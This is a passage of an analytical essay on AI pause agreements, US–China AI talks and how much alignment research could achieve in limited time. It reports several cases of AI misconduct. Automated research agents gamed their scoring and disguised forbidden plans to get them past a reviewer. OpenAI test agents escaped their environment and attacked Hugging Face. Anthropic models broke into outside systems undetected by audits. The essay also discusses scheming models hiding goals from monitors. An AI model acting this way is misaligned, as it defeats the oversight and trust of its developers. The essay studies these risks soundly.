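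OpenAI's rivals continued to release and announce new models. In August xAI released Grok 4.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause began. New products result from months of earlier work, so these releases do not show what the rivals were training during the pauses. But they suggest that no other company treated OpenAI's decision as a reason to hold back its own products.

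These episodes are evidence that an AI company can pause despite commercial pressure, since OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work without a law requiring it to. However, a company's willingness to lose two weeks is weak evidence that it would accept losing five years. OpenAI also chose what to stop and decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Under a halt or a pacing agreement, governments would make those decisions, and the company might have to wait for years.

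### Calls for a slower pace

An employees' letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

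OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The two rivals made the same promise about inspection, but neither committed to a limit on its pace of development. Evaluators could still be useful to a future agreement, because Scher's list of ways to verify research restrictions includes auditors inside companies. It would help if some were already there and knew how the companies worked.

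Amodei told the United Nations later that month that Anthropic would slow development, according to Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, in The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. Outsiders would find it hard to check such a promise without an agreed measure of speed. A company could train fewer models and still advance faster if it learned more from each training run.

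Meta was less willing. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide when to wait, which works only if every company that comes near a dangerous capability recognizes the danger and accepts the disadvantages of waiting.

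Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried two months later. In a 22 November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path", but he did not have to say whether Meta would leave that path if its competitors stayed on it.

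Reddy explains why such worries rarely lead a company to stop by itself. A company that delays a product or spends heavily on safety may lose customers, developers and investors to one that does not, and some of the leading companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition with other countries likewise keeps governments from slowing down. In the terms of the earlier game, companies and countries may both be in a trust dilemma.

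An executive may also have self-interested reasons to promise to slow down if everyone else does. He gives up nothing by making the promise if he expects someone to refuse, and if his company is ahead, a common pace would help it keep its lead. Outsiders can't tell whether the promise is sincere until somebody offers to meet the condition.

### What Washington will accept

President Trump has so far refused to slow AI development. Reddy reports that Trump preferred to leave development largely as it was, with the Department of Justice reining in companies if necessary, and that in his speech to the UN General Assembly he rejected the AI leaders' call for international cooperation. VOA reported that Trump also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, and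 thinks it is almost completely good but has some bad elements that people have to watch.

President Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, told CNBC that the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories to stay well ahead. He added, "There's no turning back on this," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). This is close to Aschenbrenner's position, and a government that holds it will not want to stop its companies long enough to lose the lead.

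The administration has accepted one form of restraint. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Signing is voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, but a company could satisfy the auditor and still develop AI as fast as before.

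American politics could change before anyone negotiates a treaty. Trump's Republican Party did badly in the midterm elections in November. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on AI chip sales. Those controls might slow China, but China would probably see them as an attempt to contain it rather than an offer of mutual restraint.

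### The talks with China

China's Commerce Ministry announced that the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House said the two governments would continue the dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

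Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the channel. An AI agent that entered computer systems in the other country without permission would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

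None of this limits the speed of development. It might prevent a war, since a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may not know whether somebody sent it. It would also create some of what a stricter agreement needs, including duties to report incidents and officials in both countries who know one another. The Chinese agenda for the next round included similar measures. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, listed a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for what each side must report and how quickly, and consequences for a side that failed to report.

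Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to count as involved.

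Xi asked for more cooperation on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). Both presidents may well want AI to stay under control, but governments cannot verify each other's intentions, so a treaty would have to turn that aim into limits on chips, training runs or research.

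The second round of the AI dialogue was separate from the summit. The governments scheduled it for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, and its results are not yet clear. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did, they would have a basis for further cooperation, though each could use better tests to release its next model sooner.

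Meanwhile, competition over chips intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese users' ability to rent advanced AI chips through data centers abroad. China threatened countermeasures but had taken none by late November, when it extended its pause on some of its own export controls. The two governments can evidently keep talking while they try to weaken each other's AI industries, but they are not yet negotiating a common limit.

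Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the current relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. This fits Stafford and Trager's finding that a close rival may prefer to race. McGuire still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks and gain some confidence in the other.

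Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The American lead may also make Washington reluctant to give anything up.

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) takes a more open view, and its full title adds "Don't count them out either." The article, published before the September summit, noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the presidents' agenda. Results since then better support the first half of the title, but two months is a short time to judge the talks by. The two countries' armed forces are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, a much simpler subject, and progress has been slow because American officials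 disagree among themselves.

Reddy expects cooperation on incidents first, then perhaps on common safety tests, and sees some chance of rules about who may use powerful models. The US and Chinese governments both want AI that can find weaknesses in computer systems, but neither wants criminals to have it. Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, many of which anyone can currently download. Of the four kinds of agreement, these measures are closest to a nonproliferation bargain, which would leave premise 1 true. Neither government has accepted a common ceiling on capability, and their talks have been about managing separate AI programs rather than merging them.

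### How likely a strict agreement is

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt the AI 2040 plan or something like it. Even with the plan in place, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. The chance of adoption without catastrophe would therefore be about 4 to 17 percent. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

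A column in Semafor likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answers such doubts partly with a historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union were practically enemies before they became allies in the Second World War, and their officials then coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together on AI in a similar way, without having to trust each other first.

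The wartime alliance between the Soviet Union and the United States shows that relations between great powers can change within months. But the two countries were already at war with a common enemy, and their cooperation collapsed soon after they won. For AI to have a similar effect, rival governments would have to fear it before it was too powerful to stop, and stay afraid for a decade or more. A serious accident might cause that fear, but it might also convince each government that it must control the technology before its rival does.

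Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends in January 2029. On that forecast, if Trump never changes his mind, there is about an even chance that full automation will arrive before another president can negotiate. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, since much of its progress depends on American research. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, China would need to reply quickly.

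These odds are only for whether governments would adopt a halt. A government pushed into a halt it thought unnecessary might hold back some chips, but governments would probably sign one only if their leaders had become much more afraid of superintelligence than they are now. Leaders that afraid would also have more reason to obey the halt and to look hard for cheating. Trump's and Xi's present attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to how their governments would behave under the conditions premise 1 describes.

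Chip smuggling is more direct evidence. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported an estimate that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the November restrictions. It estimated that smuggled chips would provide about 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and rented data centers abroad almost another third. Renting got around the controls without breaching them, but the smuggling shows that people will evade limits on AI chips when the rewards are high.

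Chip smuggling under the American export controls is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a halt. China never agreed to those controls, and American inspectors cannot search Chinese data centers for smuggled chips. Under the draft treaty, China would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors, and smugglers could no longer sell to large customers who operated openly. A state that secretly broke the treaty could still use the same smugglers. The smuggling record is therefore a reason to expect some hidden chips, but it does not show that there would be enough of them for a fast project.

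The conditional promises would be better evidence about premise 1 if somebody tested them. The US or Chinese government could offer to stop its companies' largest training runs for six months, under inspection, if the other did the same. A refusal would be some evidence that the stated willingness was insincere, and an attempt to cheat would be better evidence for premise 1 than anything companies or governments did in 2026. Neither the White House accord nor the US–China dialogue calls for such an offer. Until somebody makes one, outsiders know that companies will sometimes stop on their own for a few weeks, but not how many companies, or which governments, would stop for years if their rivals did.

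## What alignment work could achieve in the time available

Nobody knows whether alignment researchers will have months or a decade before the most capable projects reach superintelligence. Whether that is enough time depends on what kind of AI they have to align and how much of the research AI systems can do.

### Whether language models are the path

Premise 2 is that the surviving projects build successors of today's language models. The simplest reason to believe this is that developers in a hurry start from what they have. The frontier companies already own large language models, chips suited to running them and a business that pays for more of both. Switching to an untested design would give up much of this advantage, and developers who feared a rival or the end of an agreement would be especially reluctant to do so. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that language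 models also help to build their successors.

Kokotajlo notes that people have often predicted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was about to stall. He says that developers overcame every barrier these people named, each within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he argues that this matters less for AI research because developers can generate huge amounts of data about it. His argument is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction that progress will stall, though it can't show that no insurmountable barrier exists.

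Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known dissenter. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn enough about the physical world to plan in it. He would rather build systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data.

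Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, premise 2 could still hold for the systems that researchers have to align first. An AI system does not need to understand kitchens to write the code that trains another AI system. If language models became good enough at research, they might themselves discover LeCun's alternative or something better. Kokotajlo thinks there may be several such changes of method on the way to superintelligence. The final system might then look nothing like a language model, but language models would have designed it, so people would need to be able to trust their work.

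Premise 2 is more doubtful if language models stop improving before they can do research. People would then have to find the new design themselves, which could take decades. Research on a different kind of AI, such as systems that learn more as brains do, is a way to prepare for this possibility. It makes sense for some people to do this work even if most researchers accept premise 2, because few of those researchers would be ready if the premise is false.

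Research that pays off only after decades is harder to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI and use the time to make people more intelligent, because they think today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity, expects that enhancing biological brains would take more than ten years. Scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. At some point those people might have to work on real AI systems, with the risks that involves.

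Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, could be faster because the copies could think at computer speed. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. The alignment roadmap published with the AI 2040 plan gives a very tentative guess that it would take three to five years with help from powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. Projects like these need a long halt. The one other hope for a theorist with a slow research program is to state the problem clearly enough that AI systems can take it over.

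### How much time each plan would provide

The methods researchers can use depend on how much time they have. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five situations by the political will to reduce this risk. Each gives a project a different lead time, which is the months or years it can spend on safety before a rival catches up or an agreement lapses.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Lead time |
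|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, but a small team inside the company works on safety | Little or none |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone at the company works on safety | None |

Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. With ten years under plan A, they could do this and still have time to see whether the new design behaved well over years of use. Researchers could also pursue interpretability, the study of what a model is computing internally, without knowing in advance which of its methods would work. Ten years would probably be too short to enhance human intelligence biologically,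 although brain emulation might just be possible in that time.

A project with one to three years could perhaps redesign its system once. It would have to choose a few methods that already looked promising and let AI systems do much of the work. The roadmap treats brain emulation as very difficult under plan B and almost hopeless under plan C. Researchers would also have to give up on any theory they couldn't apply until it was complete.

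A company with only two to nine months must work with roughly the model it already has. Its researchers can improve the training data, test the model's behavior and study simpler models with known flaws. They cannot start again with a safer design or wait for proof that the current one is safe. Greenblatt expects the company to aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the research to AI.

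Under plan D, the safety team gets a limited share of the company's computing power and cannot delay anything. It should therefore look for fixes that burden the rest of the company so little that it has no reason to refuse them, and use the company's own models for as much safety research as possible. It has to drop methods that make a product slower, more expensive or late. Under plan E, there is almost nobody inside the project to apply any method, so Greenblatt would put effort into creating political will.

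Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7 percent under plan A to 75 percent under plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and the difference reflects care and spending on safety as well as time. Governments that had agreed to a ten-year slowdown would also be more careful and would spend more on safety each year. A careless company with ten extra years might use all of them to develop products.

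Still, premise 3 is only that aligning such systems in the time available is not known to be hopeless. By Greenblatt's figures, it isn't hopeless even under plan E, which has a one in four chance of avoiding a takeover. The premise is much easier to accept if the fast project is lawful under a pacing agreement, a situation that resembles plan A. A covert project would probably be closer to plan E, because its staff would be rushing to finish before inspectors found them and could not openly ask outside researchers for help.

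### Letting AI systems do the research

Carlsmith thinks that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and that the best hope is to have AI systems do the research. In the simplest version, people train a model that is good at research and that they have some reason to trust. Copies of it propose ways to align the next model, run the experiments and report the results. People check the results and apply the best methods. If the next model is both more capable and better aligned, it takes over the research and the process repeats.

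Carlsmith's main point about this process is that even AI researchers need time. Some experiments cannot finish until a long training run does. People also have to understand the results well enough to know whether a proposed fix works, and that gets harder as the models become more capable than they are. If each new generation of AI arrives before anybody has checked the last one, a mistake in one generation can pass into all the later ones.

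AI may also speed up safety research less than it speeds up research on making AI more capable, because safety research involves more confused questions and more answers that are hard to check. One of Greenblatt's estimates assumes that if AI multiplies the labor going into AI research by *s*, it multiplies the labor going into safety research by *s* to the power of 0.6. Safety research would then get 1.9 times as much labor when *s* is 3, and about 5 times as much when *s* is 15. At the higher level, a company that continued at full speed for a year would do the equivalent of 15 years of ordinary AI research but only about 5 years of safety research.

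Lead time is valuable because it lets a company stop making its models more capable while it keeps working on safety. On the same assumption, a two-month pause at the higher level would provide about 10 months' worth of ordinary safety labor, a nine-month pause almost 4 years' worth, and a ten-year pause about 50 years' worth. More labor does not produce proportionally more results if researchers are waiting for computing power, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

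The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, describes how a responsible company might use a short lead. It assumes plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and divides the work into four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI triples the labor going into AI research, or can do nearly everything a fairly senior research engineer does.
2. The company then puts its AI systems to work on safety while it continues to develop more capable ones. It guards against sabotage, since these systems might be misaligned.
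3. When its AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, the company stops making it more capable. It spends most of its lead making this AI trustworthy.
4. The company hands over. AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors and make the strategic decisions.

The company pauses late because a more capable AI system does more safety research in each month of the pause. The company also keeps part of its lead for the last phase, since the AI systems in charge will need time to be careful too.

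The handover is safe only if the first AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make successors that are better in all three respects, and those successors then do the same. If the first systems fall short, later generations could get worse, and people would no longer be following the work closely enough to notice.

Testing the AI's behavior cannot settle this, because the AI might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims until it can safely act on them. The roadmap therefore relies on studying similar problems in models that researchers understand better. Greenblatt guesses that about half the value will come from models that learn to scheme more or less naturally, perhaps in conditions that make scheming more likely. Another sixth would come from models that researchers train to act like schemers. The remaining third would come from models that only resemble schemers in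 some way, such as one that expresses conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. If a method reliably removes the hidden behavior in all these cases, it may also work on a real schemer.

The AI also has to be good at questions without clear answers. Current systems are better at coding than at conceptual safety research, partly because developers can check code automatically and use the result in training. One idea in the roadmap is to set tasks that the AI cannot check but people can. For example, the AI could design a rocket without testing any parts, and people could then build it and see whether it flies. Another idea is to ask the AI to rediscover unpublished research. Such training could also make the AI more capable in general, though, which might use up some of the time it was meant to save.

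Greenblatt and his co-author concede that the most likely outcome of this plan may still be a takeover by misaligned AI. They think the plan is a good use of very little time, but they don't claim that the time is enough.

With ten years, the plan is similar but much less hurried. Developers would first create AI as capable as top human experts and make it honest and cooperative. They would then run vast numbers of copies to work out how to build systems that people could understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could finish in a few years.

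### What automated researchers have achieved

The most direct evidence on this approach is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It tested whether AI agents could repair ten known faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). The three did the work during a fellowship program at Anthropic.

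For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their findings. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on test questions or on a stronger model's answers, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

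The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behavior a method covers:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 percent of the gap between 0.6 and 1.0. For each fault, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five tests. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions they closed, so an agent that failed to improve the model on even one test got zero.

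The agents found working methods for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. In every case, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied the best methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. The methods also improved nearly all the results in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations and talks with another model to see whether it will misbehave.

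Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. These researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, whereas the researchers earned $150 an hour.

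However, the comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could see each result and improve their method, but the human researchers had to submit an idea and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues also took the agents' best result from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents clearly outperformed people, and they suggest that people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine them.

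In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea. These runs did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that agents working on a well-defined problem may not need much expert guidance, which would greatly help a company with only a few months.

The fixes may have harmed the models more than the headline results suggest. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but their samples were so small that they could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models became worse at following precise instructions after each of the ten fixes, and for five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These drops were within the margin of error, so some could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. A company under commercial pressure might refuse a fix with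 this side effect.

The experiment closest to the roadmap used a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

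If results like this hold up, even a plan D team could make good use of them, because adding 2,400 examples takes few resources. But the agents were trying to improve their score in the Petri conversations, and Chen and colleagues judged the winner using the same kind of conversation. The repaired model was also only slightly stronger than the one that repaired it, so we can't infer that a model could repair a successor far more capable than itself.

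Other work supports the narrower conclusion that agents can fix faults people know how to measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and compliance with some disguised harmful requests, with little human help. Anthropic also reported in April 2026 that agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. However, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. That is a bad sign for plans that depend on vast numbers of AI agents doing research together.

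Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some copied the format of a test into their training data or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating. They warn that a model that optimized harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

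This supports premise 3, because researchers with little time could make real progress on failures they can measure. It is much weaker evidence about failures that no test detects. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous behavior may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They also did not check whether their repairs would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models better agents.

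### Failures that the tests missed

An incident outside these experiments in July 2026 was less encouraging. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI had not asked them to. Kokotajlo thinks the incident combined behaviors that researchers had already seen separately, and he expects AI with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously.

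The attack shows that a leading company could lose control of capable agents without intending to give them a dangerous goal. It does not show that the agents wanted power or had any plan beyond the test. People discovered the attack and could study it afterward, which might not have been possible with a system that was better at concealment.

Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and its inquiry is more informative about alignment research. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits for misaligned behavior gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found, and that it could not identify a single cause. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that one contributing problem, biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it thinks changes to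 training may be responsible.

This is how engineering usually improves. After something goes wrong, people work out part of the reason and test for it the next time. This can work well as long as the failures are survivable. But the Anthropic inquiry weakens any argument that a model is safe because it passed its audits, including the kind of audits Chen and colleagues used to judge their repairs.

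Today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating by its automated researchers, because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models. If it stops being true, a company could have far more AI researchers while knowing much less about what they were doing. A company has to find a problem before it can act on it, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

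### How hard the problem is

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are not close to solving alignment. They argue that companies do not understand what goals their training creates. Sugar provides energy, so natural selection favored people who liked it, but those people invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, a model rewarded for helpful behavior might develop a goal that coincided with reward in training but had little to do with helping anyone. Once the model was powerful enough, it could pursue that goal instead.

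They also think people cannot rely on learning from mistakes. Researchers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will act once it is strong enough. Engineers have often lost space probes to faults that showed up only after launch, when nobody could reach the probe to repair it. They could still build another probe, but a similar failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

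Herd replies that these arguments are strong but far from certain. The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce goals that don't match its measure of success, but developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. They can choose a model's training examples, look inside it and start again if they dislike the result. They may also get some warning from models that are dangerous enough to behave badly but too weak to win. None of this guarantees success, but to justify near-certainty of doom, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all of it will fail.

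The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter because both sides would have expected much of it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would expect repairs to work on small models that cannot deceive their trainers, and audits to miss the serious problems. Herd would expect a mixture of useful methods and alarming failures if alignment is neither very easy nor nearly impossible. The results do count against the view that alignment is so easy that companies will solve it in the course of normal business, since two leading companies failed to anticipate what their own agents did.

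Testing a model capable of hiding its goals would be more telling. Researchers could give a model a concealed goal, have a separate group try to remove it, and check whether the removal worked when the model had a chance to act unobserved. Repeated success with increasingly capable models would support Herd. If the methods kept fixing visible faults but failed to remove concealed goals, Yudkowsky and Soares's position would look much stronger.

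Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment if they had enough time and carried out the AI 2040 plan very well. But he does not expect them to solve it in time, and he thinks three months is absurdly short for such a deep problem. His main reason is that a clever, misaligned AI could hide its failures until people could no longer correct them, so researchers would not get the quick feedback that engineers usually rely on to improve things.

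### Whether a pause would hold back alignment research

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment research depends on feedback from real systems. Researchers try a method on a capable model, see what goes wrong and improve the method. In her view, the years before large language models were a kind of pause for alignment, in which theorists had no such systems to study and made little progress. A new pause would keep researchers from studying better models while chips continued to improve. When it ended, developers could use the new chips to jump suddenly to systems nobody had studied.

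The study by Chen and colleagues supports the claim about feedback. Their agents succeeded by trying about 150 methods per fault, and the human researchers, who got no feedback, did worse. The experiments also needed a capable model to run the agents, so nobody could have done this work in 2015, however much time they had.

But a halt would still allow a great deal of this work. Half an hour on one chip of the kind Chen and colleagues used is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of what the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for further training of an existing model. The treaty would also let people keep using models as capable as the ones that ran the agents. Researchers could spend years studying the systems they already had, which they understand far less well than they would like. However, they would be unable to study more capable systems, which may have different faults.

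Carlsmith accepts much of Belrose's point but draws a different conclusion. He thinks an agreement should deliberately leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI, because the extra time is mainly for this research. He would prefer to restrain AI development in stages, allowing each new level of capability once developers have met the safety standard for it. This would give researchers new systems to learn from and time to study each one before the next.

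Allowing the research also creates problems. Alignment researchers need capable models and large amounts of computing power, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. Before approving the next stage, inspectors would need to see how a company had built its system. Carlsmith expects that if some inspectors came from a rival country, the company's government would assume that secrets would leak, perhaps into a covert project. A complete halt would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would leave researchers with nothing new to study.

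Belrose's warning about a sudden leap applies to any agreement that stops training but lets chips accumulate. The AI 2040 plan tries to reduce this risk by making new data centers easy to destroy if the agreement fails, and a halt could reduce it by closing chip factories. Neither measure would help if a much better algorithm had already been discovered but not yet used.

The argument from feedback also applies to the timing of a pause. Pausing at today's level would be safer, but researchers would have less capable assistants and could not examine the systems they were most worried about. If the pause came just below superintelligence, they would have much better assistants and more relevant systems to study, provided that those systems were not already deceiving them. The AI 2040 plan puts its long stop at the level of the best human experts for this reason. Whether that is too late depends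 on how well people could detect misalignment in a system at that level, and the failed audits of 2026 are a reason to stop somewhat earlier.

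## How to divide effort between alignment and restraint

Alignment researchers could make good use of extra time, but someone has to secure that time for them, and few people understand the danger well enough to work on either problem. Premise 4 is that extra effort on alignment reduces risk more than the same effort spent on tightening the international regime.

In 2025, a commenter on *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement* wanted more people to work on aligning language models. The commenter guessed that many in the field ignore campaigns for a pause because cutting the risk of misalignment from about 70 percent to 35 percent seems more realistic, and expected developers to "barrel forward through any plausible pause movement". The post's author doubted that getting from 70 to 35 percent was any easier than getting from 35 to 5. The commenter had no hope of reaching 5 percent,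 but a lot of hope of improving on what the companies would do by themselves.

These two steps are nearly the same size. The first would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 30 to 65 percent, and the second from 65 to 95 percent. Someone who wants to improve those chances as much as possible should prefer whichever step takes less effort, but anyone who considers a risk above 5 percent intolerable needs both, however hard the second is.

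The post's author had come to see this difference as one reason people disagree. The author thought it at least 60 percent likely that solving alignment would take a pause of six years or more, and used to tell people that rushing would be irresponsible even at 15 percent. But a person who really believed 15 percent would probably have other beliefs to match. They might worry mainly about dangers in the other 85 percent of cases, and might prefer a good chance of halving the risk to a poor chance of making it acceptable. The author had no strong reply to this, but still thought a long pause was necessary.

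The two also disagreed about the politics of a pause. The commenter expected the public to become alarmed in time, but thought there would still be no pause once governments and armed forces understood what AGI could do for them. The post's author had shelved a plan to get more people thinking seriously about alignment, because it now seemed possible to make a pause respectable. The author cited the national security figures who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and thought a determined effort by Dario Amodei, or by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, would make a huge difference.

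Amodei has since called for a slower pace, but President Trump has refused one. So far, prominent people have changed AI companies' statements much more easily than US government policy.

### A worked example

A simple formula helps to compare the two kinds of work. Let *s* be the chance that restraint succeeds, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it fails, and *b* the risk if it succeeds. Then:

risk = s × b + (1 − s) × a

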